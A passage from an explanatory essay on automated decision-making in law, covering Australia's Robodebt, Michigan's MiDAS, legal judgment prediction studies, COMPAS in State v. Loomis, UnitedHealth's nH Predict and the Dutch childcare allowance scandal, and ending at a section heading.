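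4. Suppose, to simplify the real income test, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The software then finds an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, and sets her debt at A$2,600.

She owes nothing, because her entitlement depends by law on what she earned in each fortnight, and she earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. The average would be right only for someone with steady earnings. ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes an analysis of government data by the social policy professor Peter Whiteford, which showed that almost no benefit recipients with earnings had a completely stable income.

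Officials had used averaging before, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Under Robodebt, the department treated it as proof. Once the software found a gap, the recipient had to explain it, and if she didn't, the department raised a debt and collected the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, so some people needed payslips at least five years old, from employers who might have closed. By law, the department had to show that a debt existed, and Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, lists the reversal of this burden of proof among the scheme's legal faults, along with the averaging itself and the lack of evidence for the debts.

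The Federal Court puts the debts unlawfully asserted under Robodebt at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Carney, using the Royal Commission's figures, gives 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. Robodebt increased the number of debts raised from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and many who did won. About 210 first-level rulings went against the scheme, and the government appealed none of them. First-level hearings were private and their reasons unpublished, whereas an appeal would have led to a public ruling that could have undone every other debt. Carney, citing the Royal Commission, concludes that the government avoided appeals for this reason. The rulings therefore helped only the recipients who won them, and the software kept producing the same kind of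 debt for others.

The scheme ended once the dispute reached the Federal Court. In November 2019, in a case brought by former recipient Deanna Amato, the court ruled that a debt based on averaging was legally irrational. A class action began the same month, and the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in late 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. In early 2015 officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need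 a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later said that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. It also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, almost three years before it ended.

On this record, the fault lay mostly in the rule and the procedures around it, not in the data. An accurate annual figure from the tax office could still produce a false debt because the software's rule differed from the statute's. The burden of proof fell on the wrong side, and appeals corrected individual debts without fixing their cause. Some recipients really had been overpaid, and the later settlement has a category for people whose recalculated debts were at least as large as the amount collected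 from them.

### Compensation and reform

The Royal Commission made public thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class used them to argue that senior officials had committed misfeasance in public office, which means knowingly or recklessly exceeding their powers in a way likely to cause harm. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and the Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on the misfeasance claim, though Justice Beach thought it stronger for the period after 2017. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

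Of the new money, A$475 million is for compensation. People from whom the government collected a debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Others can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them, and anyone with a larger claim can request an individual assessment. For the first time, the settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death. It excludes people who gave their real income in reply to the department's letter and were charged on that basis, because their debts were not based on averaging.

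AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that payments would go out before the end of 2026. Evidence before the court gave later dates, with the fixed payments finished by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028. Parliament passed a bill in September 2026 to protect the payments from tax and from benefit income tests, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Caulfield's (2026) *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* reported in August that the litigation's funder had appealed over its A$35 million share.

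Reform has gone furthest on appeals. A new tribunal opened in October 2024 that can publish its first-level rulings and must tell ministers about systemic problems. It had finished 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025, but by the end of July it had published 55 first-level and 49 second-level decisions on social security. So outsiders could still find it hard to see a pattern of losses.

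Reform of automation itself has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a single legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations of how each system works, and published rules and algorithms that experts could check. An expert able to read Robodebt's rules in 2015 could have found the averaging step in minutes. The commission also recommended a body to audit such systems. The government published a consultation paper in November 2024, which Carney criticises for leaving out monitoring and enforcement, and did not return to the subject until July 2026. Carney thinks a future scheme could still keep its workings secret.

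### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and treated certain mismatches as possible fraud. Until August 2015, it could also decide, with no human involvement, that a claimant had committed fraud.

Fraud in Michigan requires intent, so a mismatch is weak evidence of it. The claimant may have misread a form, or the employer may have entered the wrong date. A finding of fraud also cost claimants far more than an ordinary overpayment. Someone overpaid by $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest, made up of the $1,000 and a $4,000 penalty.

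According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court, MiDAS established intent by sending an online questionnaire that asked whether they had deliberately given false information. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. The questionnaire didn't explain why the claimant was under suspicion, and it went to an account on the agency's website that people who had found work and stopped claiming had little reason to check. Many learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. The claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, so that a person who worked in January and claimed honestly in March appeared to have hidden income in March. Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period.

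After federal officials raised concerns, the agency checked 22,427 of the automated findings and reversed 93 percent of them. A later review covered all 40,195 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 85 percent of the findings, affecting about 34,000 people, were wrong. A reversal meant that the claimant had not committed fraud, though some claimants may still have been overpaid. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44 percent of those findings were wrong. Findings of fraud were unreliable in both groups, though the comparison slightly overstates the staff's relative accuracy if they handled the clearer cases.

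When Michigan's MiDAS system spread claimants' earnings across weeks, it produced false earnings records, and it treated a failure to respond as intent to defraud. Claimants had to disprove accusations they did not know about, and the deadline to appeal passed before they could act. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state settled for $20 million.

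### Do coded rules make decisions consistent?

The usual argument for fixed rules is that they treat like cases alike, and the Social Security tables do so to a real extent. Two 52-year-olds with the same four findings get the same answer, whereas two occupational experts might have disagreed. But the findings still depend on the judge. A judge who asks about shopping bags and one who doesn't could put the same woman in different tables, and under the fixed rules that small difference in questioning would lead to opposite results.

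Robodebt's single formula treated unlike cases alike. If a man earned A$500 every fortnight of the year, reported none of it, and claimed benefits in the same 13 fortnights as the woman in the example, the software would assign both of them a debt of A$2,600, even though she had reported her income correctly. The law distinguishes between them by when they earned the money, which averaging ignores. Robodebt also treated like cases differently, because a person who had kept her payslips could disprove the debt and another with the same work history but no payslips could not.

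Automation also repeats a mistake faster than people would. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's remark that the system was "extremely rigid" once its rules had been coded. An official who wrongly averaged one person's income might have noticed the mistake after several complaints, or a colleague might have calculated the income differently. Officials are inconsistent too, as the American asylum rulings showed, but their errors would not all have been in the same direction.

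One advantage of uniform mistakes is that they can be traced. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts based on it and refund them in bulk, and Michigan could recheck every case that MiDAS had decided. Nobody has a list of the claimants who lost because a judge, like Campbell's, didn't ask about lifting. But agencies start such a search only when someone with authority admits that the rule is wrong, and in Australia that took more than four years.

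A coded rule that was correct at first can also become wrong if the law changes and the software isn't updated. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the Australian government, published a report subtitled *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't* on software that suspends or cancels unemployment payments. According to Carney, the department responsible had failed to bring the software into line with the legislation.

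## Does predicting what a court will do amount to applying the law?

A statistical model learns from past court decisions, so nobody has to translate a statute into code. Its makers can test it by measuring how often it correctly predicts later decisions. Whether predicting decisions accurately amounts to applying the law depends on what law is, and one influential American theory defines law as a prediction of what courts will do.

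### Holmes and the bad man

Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, defined the law in *The Path of the Law* (1897) as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". He was explaining what clients pay lawyers for. He asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone without a conscience who wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. This man doesn't care whether a legal duty follows from ethics or logic, or whether he owes a given sum as a fine or a tax. He wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him.

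Holmes also denied that judges decide cases the way people do sums. Anyone can give a conclusion a logical form, he wrote, but behind that form the judge has decided which social interests matter more, often without realizing it. If he was right, a program that follows only the text of the rules will miss some of what decides cases, while a program trained on decisions might capture it.

Holmes wrote that the future of legal study belongs to "the man of statistics", a remark that promoters of prediction software like to quote. But he wanted statistics and economics to help lawyers find out whether an old rule still served a purpose. When he turned from clients to judges, he said they had a duty to weigh social advantage, and he did not suggest that they should forecast their own rulings.

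### Hart's scorer

Hart answered the prediction theory in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He accepted that the theory might describe what private people and their lawyers say about the law, but thought it could not describe what a judge says. A judge who asks what the law requires is looking for a reason to decide, and a forecast of her own decision gives her no reason. The legal philosopher John Finnis quotes Hart as saying that a judge's statement of a valid rule is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision".

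Hart compared a court to the scorer in a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Then they appoint a scorer, and "the score is what the scorer says it is" in the sense that his rulings are final. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it, so he can be wrong even though his ruling stands. If he were free to award points as he liked, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". In the ordinary game, a player who says that the batsman has scored a run is applying the rule unofficially, not predicting the scorer's ruling.

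The same reasoning applies to a court that uses prediction software to make its decisions. If the judges always followed the program's forecast of their ruling, every forecast would come true, whatever it was, so the program's accuracy would no longer measure anything.

Some of the American legal realists would have replied that Hart expected too much of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*, the realists thought that legal reasons can justify more than one outcome in most disputes that reach a court. On this view, knowing which outcomes they could justify is of little help to judges, and scholars would do better to study which facts actually lead to which decisions. The weakness of this programme is that it needs good predictions, and the encyclopedia describes the record of the leading social-science models of judging as "better than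 coin-tosses, but not much".

Hart conceded that when it is unclear how a rule applies, a guarded prediction is often all that a lawyer can usefully offer. Where a rule is clear, he argued, predictions work because judges accept the rule. We can predict that a chess player will move her bishop diagonally because we know she treats the rule as binding. A program could learn the same pattern from thousands of games, but it would classify a sideways bishop move as rare rather than illegal.

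He also distinguished a chess player's move from that of a baby who happens to push a piece to the right square. The player may not think about the rule as she moves, but she would cite it if challenged and object if her opponent broke it. So a judge who decides on a hunch may still be applying the law, if she would genuinely justify the result by a rule she already accepted. A statistical model has no such commitment to a rule, and the true explanation of its score is that past cases with similar features ended in a certain way.

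### The Legal Singularity

*The Legal Singularity* (2023), by University of Toronto law professors Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie, makes an ambitious modern case for prediction. Alarie co-founded Blue J, a company that sells predictive software to tax professionals. Aidid and Alarie argue that legal uncertainty does harm because people who can't afford a lawyer often can't find out what the law requires of them, and wealthy parties can exploit the doubt. They expect better prediction to reduce this uncertainty until "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution".

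In the future they describe, precise instructions replace vague standards. A driver might get a speed limit adjusted for the traffic and her experience, instead of a duty to drive reasonably. A network of automated systems and people would make millions of decisions in place of today's courts. As evidence that this is feasible, they report that their models predict outcomes with over 90 percent accuracy under the economic substance doctrine, an American tax rule for disregarding deals whose only real purpose is to save tax.

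In *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, a mostly favourable review, Alschner (2024) objects that this kind of software can't deliver what the book promises. A model that classifies workers correctly in four cases out of five gives a client what he calls "soft" predictability, as does a lawyer's best guess about a court. Even at 90 percent accuracy, one taxpayer in ten gets the wrong answer. Certainty requires fully specified law, which rules-as-code projects try to produce, but the book says little about them.

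Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, argues that the book mistakes one half of legal reasoning for the whole. Courts correct past errors through appeals and repeated litigation, and a learning algorithm can plausibly imitate that. But courts also extend old concepts to new kinds of facts, sometimes departing from a precedent while applying it. Markou thinks that prediction from past data can't reproduce this, however accurate it becomes. He also holds that the delays built into legal procedure, which allow time for argument, reasons and appeal, help keep the law open to revision, and that a legal order that removed them would no longer be law.

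Aidid and Alarie reply that such critics are defending a system that already fails many people. Their reply has merit, because a tenant who has never had legal advice loses little if a program gives her a forecast that is right nine times out of ten. Markou accepts that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but objects that the public would have even less access to the choice of data, thresholds and suppliers than it now has to the courts. The tenant could accept both arguments, because she can use a forecast to decide whether to sue without a court using it to decide her case.

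### How a program learns to predict judgments

Researchers call this work legal judgment prediction. They collect a large set of past judgments and label each one by its outcome, such as "violation" or "no violation" of a particular human right. They then turn the text into features, which in simple systems are counts of words and short phrases. Training gives each word or phrase a weight, and the researchers then test the program on judgments kept out of training.

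A program that predicts the outcome of complaints about police violence might start from −0.5, add 0.7 if the text contains "injuries" and 0.9 if it contains "solitary cell", and subtract 0.6 for "prompt investigation". A text with "injuries" and "prompt investigation" would score −0.4, and the program would predict no violation. A text with "injuries" and "solitary cell" would score 1.1, and it would predict a violation. The phrases have these weights because they appeared more often in one group of judgments than in the other, and none of them is a legal criterion.

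The outcome that programs predict depends on the legal system. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examined 31 datasets in six languages, many of them Chinese, in which programs predict the criminal charge, the relevant article of the code or the length of a prison sentence. Elsewhere, programs often predict only whether a party won. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) criticises this simplification. A claimant who lost for lack of evidence gets the same label as one whose claim had no basis in law, although the first decision may be no guide to how a similar claimant with better evidence would fare.

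### The studies

Attempts to predict US Supreme Court decisions go back to the 1950s. Cui and colleagues mention an early experiment in which researchers used 26 factual elements to predict 28 cases on the right to a lawyer, with 14 cases for training and 14 for testing. Because there were more elements than training cases, many different sets of weights could have fitted the first 14 equally well.

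A later contest compared how well a statistical model and legal experts predicted the Supreme Court's decisions in its 2002 term. The model used only a few crude characteristics of each case, such as which appeals court it came from and what kind of party was appealing. Its only information about the legal arguments was whether that party had claimed that a law or practice was unconstitutional. The experts could use everything they knew about the law and the justices. The model predicted 75 percent of the outcomes correctly and the experts 59 percent.

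In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman extended the exercise to almost the whole history of the court. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and updated it as it moved forward in time. For each case it used only information available before the decision. According to Eliot (2020), in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, it covered 28,000 case outcomes and more than 240,000 justices' votes between 1816 and 2015. It correctly predicted about 70.2 percent of the outcomes and 71.9 percent of the votes.

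Those figures should be compared with the results of simple guessing. In modern times the Supreme Court has reversed the lower court in most of the cases it has agreed to hear, so a person who always guessed "reverse" would do fairly well. Over the last century of the data, Katz's team beat a simple guessing rule, tuned with hindsight to the same cases, by nearly 5 percent, a real but modest gain given two centuries of data.

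The best-known European experiment was reported in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016). It used 584 judgments on three rights: freedom from torture and inhuman treatment, the right to a fair trial, and respect for private and family life. Half of the judgments had found a violation, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The program, which used phrases and clusters of related words, predicted the outcome correctly 79 percent of the time on average. The section of each judgment describing the circumstances of the case was the most useful for prediction. Aletras and colleagues saw this as support for the realist view that judges respond mainly to the facts.

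Masha Medvedeva and two colleagues went further in 2020, covering nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, again with equal numbers of cases for each outcome. Average accuracy was 75 percent when the training and test cases came from the same years. It fell to between 58 and 68 percent when the program learned from earlier cases and predicted later ones, as a real forecaster would.

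They also gave the program only the judges' surnames, and it was still right 65 percent of the time. The names often reveal which country is being sued, because the judge elected for that country normally sits on the case when a full chamber hears it. Some countries lose far more often than others, sometimes with good reason. The test can't separate the effect of the country from that of the judges' personal leanings, and either way the program had no information about what had happened to the applicant.

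A program with a good average score can also do badly on some kinds of claim. In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2023) separated the rights that the European court found violated from those that an applicant had relied on without success. Their best F1 scores, which are out of 100 and fall when a program misses cases or raises false alarms, were 77 for successful claims and 24 for unsuccessful ones. A court has to recognise unsuccessful claims too, since they mark the limits of a right.

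### Facts from a judgment already written

A more basic problem with the European experiments was that the program took the facts of each case from the published judgment, which did not exist until the court had decided. Cui and colleagues define the "facts" in such datasets as those "summarized by the judge". Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, meaning that the input contains information about the outcome being predicted.

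Leakage can happen even when no sentence gives away the result. Suppose a prisoner complains that guards beat him. A judgment that finds a violation may spend four paragraphs on his medical records, while one that rejects the complaint may mention that he told no doctor about his injuries. Both accounts can be accurate, but their writers chose details that support the result, and a program can learn to recognise those choices. This also weakens the argument for realism. The facts section may predict the outcome so well because its writers had the outcome in mind.

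The Aletras team would have preferred to use the original applications to the court but had no access to them. One partial remedy is to use the statement of facts that the court publishes when it notifies a government of a complaint, often long before it rules. Katz's team avoided the problem by limiting its program to information available before each decision.

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers and found that only about 7 percent, or roughly ten, actually predicted court decisions. The others may still be useful, for example to a researcher who wants to sort thousands of old judgments by outcome, but their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a program would predict the outcome of an undecided claim.

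Large language models add another source of leakage. A model's training text may include the judgment itself, or news reports and later cases that mention who won, so the model may reproduce a known result instead of predicting it. The cleanest remedy is to test the model only on cases decided after its training data ends. Such tests are small. The US Supreme Court, for example, hears only about 60 cases a year. If a model got 42 of 60 right, its accuracy on the test would be 70 percent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60 to about 80 percent. Its developers will probably have replaced it before a second year of cases is available. Sun and colleagues, whose survey includes work up to July 2026, still list robustness over time among the subjects that need research.

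### What accuracy measures

Accuracy is relevant to the results test, but as with the housing benefit scores, it measures how often the program agrees with the people who decided the cases, not whether it agrees with the law. Predicting the refusal of Carmen Campbell's disability claim would have raised a program's accuracy score, even though the judge had failed to ask her about lifting.

A program's accuracy is not evidence that it passes the grounds test. Eliot quotes a fanciful example of a judge who rules for plaintiffs 84 percent of the time after breakfast at McDonald's, and for defendants 90 percent of the time after breakfast at Dunkin' Donuts. A lawyer would have good reason to use those figures when deciding whether to settle, but could not ask the judge to rule for a client on the ground that the judge had eaten at McDonald's.

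The real figures for the American asylum judges mentioned earlier, one of whom admitted 5 percent of applicants and the other 88 percent, illustrate the same point. Suppose each judge heard 100 randomly assigned applicants. Together they would admit 93 people, so a program with no information about the applicants or the judge would do best to predict refusal every time, and it would be right in 107 of 200 cases, or 53.5 percent. If it had the judge's name, it could predict refusal for one judge and admission for the other, which would raise its accuracy to 91.5 percent. The improvement would come entirely from a fact that should make no difference to an applicant's rights. Leaving out the name for that reason would make the program fairer but less accurate. A court could also use these figures to check whether its judges were treating applicants alike.

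These studies do not address the procedure test, because none of them gave the person affected a chance to respond to the prediction.

A change in the law creates a different difficulty. Markou cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who observed that a new precedent can overrule old ones, whereas a new data point is only added to the rest. Suppose officials have refused the fictitious housing benefit to all 40 past claimants who had a lodger, because they thought such people did not "live alone". The highest court then rules that a lodger doesn't matter and awards the benefit to the 41st. Every claimant with a lodger is now entitled to the same treatment, but a model that estimates the chance of success from the record would give the next one a chance of 1 in 41, or about 2 percent. Its developers could delete the 40 old refusals, but first someone would have to read the ruling and decide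 which past cases it affects. That person would be interpreting the law, and the model would only reproduce the interpretation.

A model has even less to work from when a case has no precedent. Hart argued that the people who banned vehicles from the park in his example had not yet decided whether peace there mattered more than the pleasure of a child with an electric toy car. Someone has to decide that when the case arises. A model trained on past park fines would still produce a score, based on whatever the toy car had in common with the vans and bicycles in its data. Unless its developers had added a check for unfamiliar cases, the score would not show that the case was new.

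## Does a statistical score measure what the law asks about?

The programs in the court studies learned from rulings that judges had made under the law, but many of the scores that public bodies use come from models that predict events, such as an arrest or a patient's discharge from a nursing home. A model can learn to predict only what somebody has recorded, and a statute may set a criterion that no database contains, such as whether a defendant is dangerous. The developers then choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that criterion.

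### Sixty percent of what?

In an invented example, a statute lets judges detain a defendant before trial only if he is likely to commit a violent offence when released. Court files don't record who was dangerous, so developers train a model to predict rearrest. It rates 200 of 1,000 released defendants as high-risk. Police rearrest 120 of the 200, but only 12 of them for violence. The other 108 are rearrested for offences such as shoplifting, drug possession and driving without a licence.

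The developers can accurately report that a high-risk defendant has a 60 percent risk of rearrest. But his risk of arrest for violence, the closest thing in the records to the danger the statute describes, is 6 percent. A judge who detained all 200 high-risk defendants would lock up 188 people whom police would not have arrested for violence. The score is still somewhat useful. If police arrested 16 of the other 800 defendants for violence, or 2 percent, the high-risk group's rate was three times as high. But whether a 6 percent chance makes violence "likely" is a legal question, and a judge who sees only the 60 percent figure has no reason to consider it.

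The developers could train the model on violent arrests instead, but they would have only 28 examples. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime, because police arrest some innocent people and never hear of some assaults. In each of two hypothetical neighbourhoods, 30 of every 100 released defendants commit a new offence. Police arrest 20 of the 30 in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 10 in the other. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate defendants in the first neighbourhood twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

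*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that, for this reason, arrest data probably overstate the risk that Black Americans pose. The paper calls what the developers want to know the "construct" and the recorded stand-in the "target". Another example is ImpactPro, software that chooses patients for extra medical help. Its construct is how much care a patient needs, and its target is how much her care costs, which is very little if she is sick but can't get to a doctor.

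A model that predicts a sensible target can still base its decisions on bad grounds. Idaho used a statistical model to set the budgets of disabled adults who received state help. According to *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024), a lawsuit revealed that a record of "other neurological impairment(s)" cut a person's budget by $8,095, and a high need for help with feeding cut it by $5,715. An official could not justify these cuts by telling a claimant that her impairment or her trouble with feeding had reduced her need for help. The cuts probably arose because the inputs overlapped. People who need help with feeding usually need other help too, so the cost of each need is hard to estimate separately. The model may add too much for one need and subtract the excess for another. The total can then be about right for a typical person but badly wrong for someone with an unusual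 combination of needs.

### COMPAS and Eric Loomis

COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that Northpointe built for prison and probation services. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new offence, and a new violent offence. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS scores were high for all three risks. The sentencing judge cited them when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

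Loomis appealed, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) became the leading American decision on such scores. The court acknowledged a large gap between what COMPAS predicts and what a sentencing judge must decide. It quoted the state's own guidance that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The score compares him with a group, which is a separate difficulty when a court must judge him as an individual. Sentencing serves deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution as well as public safety, and a forecast of new offences has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves for the offence already committed.

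The court still allowed judges to use COMPAS as one factor among several. They may consult it when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and when setting the conditions of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be. It also can't be the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report must warn judges that:

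- Northpointe keeps the weights secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that the tool rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. When the choice is between probation and prison, a judge who finds that supervision would be unsafe has in effect decided on prison. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had given other reasons and later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it tips a close case, it has determined the result. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. *Criminal Law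 Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, doubted that the written warnings would help judges decide how much weight to give the score.

Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, including 12 earlier arrests, but neither he nor the justices could check how the formula combined them. Justice Abrahamson recalled that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Yet the court had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

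The evidence on accuracy is mixed. A New York study put the accuracy of COMPAS's general scale at 71 percent. A Californian study found that this scale met the conventional standard for such tools but that the violence scale did not, so COMPAS was weaker at predicting violence, the risk that matters most to public safety. Wang and colleagues report a later experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found COMPAS no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula with two inputs also did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137. If two inputs are enough, a legislature could print the formula in a statute and any defendant could work out his own score. But the simple formula also predicts rearrest, so it would have the same gap between that proxy and actual danger.

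In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Part of the disagreement is mathematical. In an invented example, a high score means a 60 percent chance of rearrest and a low score means 20 percent, whatever the defendant's race. In one group of 100 people, 50 have high scores, so 20 of the 60 who are not rearrested have a high score, or 33 percent. In another group of 100, only 20 have high scores, so 8 of the 72 who are not rearrested have one, or 11 percent. The score means the same thing in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are three times as likely to have a high score in the first. When groups have different rearrest rates, no imperfect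 score can both mean the same thing in each group and have equal error rates. If the rates differ partly because of policing, using rearrest as a proxy for reoffending causes some of the harm.

### How long a patient should stay

Medicare is the American government's health insurance, mainly for older people, and under Medicare Advantage private insurers provide it. By statute, Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will stay by comparing her with earlier patients.

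The estimate doesn't establish whether a patient meets the statutory test. A patient with an estimate of 17 days may still need daily therapy on the eighteenth, and another may be ready to go home on the tenth. Some earlier patients may also have left because their insurer stopped paying, so the estimate may partly reflect old coverage decisions. A federal rule issued in April 2023, for coverage from January 2024, requires these insurers to decide medical necessity based on each patient's circumstances, including her medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. An average from other patients can't meet that requirement by itself.

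The dispute in court is over how UnitedHealth used the estimate. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients' families claim that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days. One percent of a 20-day estimate is about five hours, so the goal would have left almost no room for individual differences if managers had applied it to each patient, but more if they had applied it to an average.

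UnitedHealth Group denies the claim. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians can refuse coverage on medical grounds, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, can approve a stay or refer it to a physician. They use the tool to help plan a patient's discharge and schedule reviews of her case. So even on the company's account, the estimate can influence when someone considers whether to end her coverage.

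Press reports often give nH Predict an "error rate" of 90 percent. Potter traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed their denials and that about 90 percent of the appealed denials were reversed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The 18 reversals would show that the insurer made mistakes, but not how often or whether the tool caused them.

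In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two are based on the insurance contract and concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court therefore won't rule on whether the patients were entitled to more care. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) records that by August the lawyers had questioned no witnesses under oath and had not argued whether the case could proceed as a class action. Nearly three years after the lawsuit began, no court had decided whether nH Predict determined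 anyone's coverage.

### Choosing whom to suspect

The Dutch tax administration used a model to score applications for childcare allowance by the risk that they were incorrect, and officials examined those with high scores. The administration paid the allowance to parents in advance, at first with little checking, but became much stricter after a criminal fraud came to light in 2013. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and called this discriminatory.

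The score exposed some parents to a harsh rule, although it didn't itself cancel anyone's allowance. Smuha explains that the administration read the law as "all or nothing", so a parent who couldn't document the hours of childcare or her own contribution had to repay the full year's allowance, even if she had acted in good faith. A parent who had received €9,000 and couldn't prove a payment of €150 owed €9,000. A parent with the same gap in her records but a low score might never have heard from an official. Wang and colleagues put the number of parents wrongly accused of fraud at 30,000. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

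An incorrect application is a poor proxy for fraud, which involves dishonesty. Families with irregular work, several childminders or poor Dutch will make more mistakes on a form without being less honest. Using scores to choose which files to check can also distort the data for the next version of a model. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 families, 100 have a fault in their paperwork. If officials check 500 families from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find about 50 faults in the first and 10 in the second. Developers who then treated every unchecked file as correct would record a fault rate of 5 percent for the first group and 1 percent for the second, and officials using the next model would again check more families from the first group.

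### The case against predictive optimization

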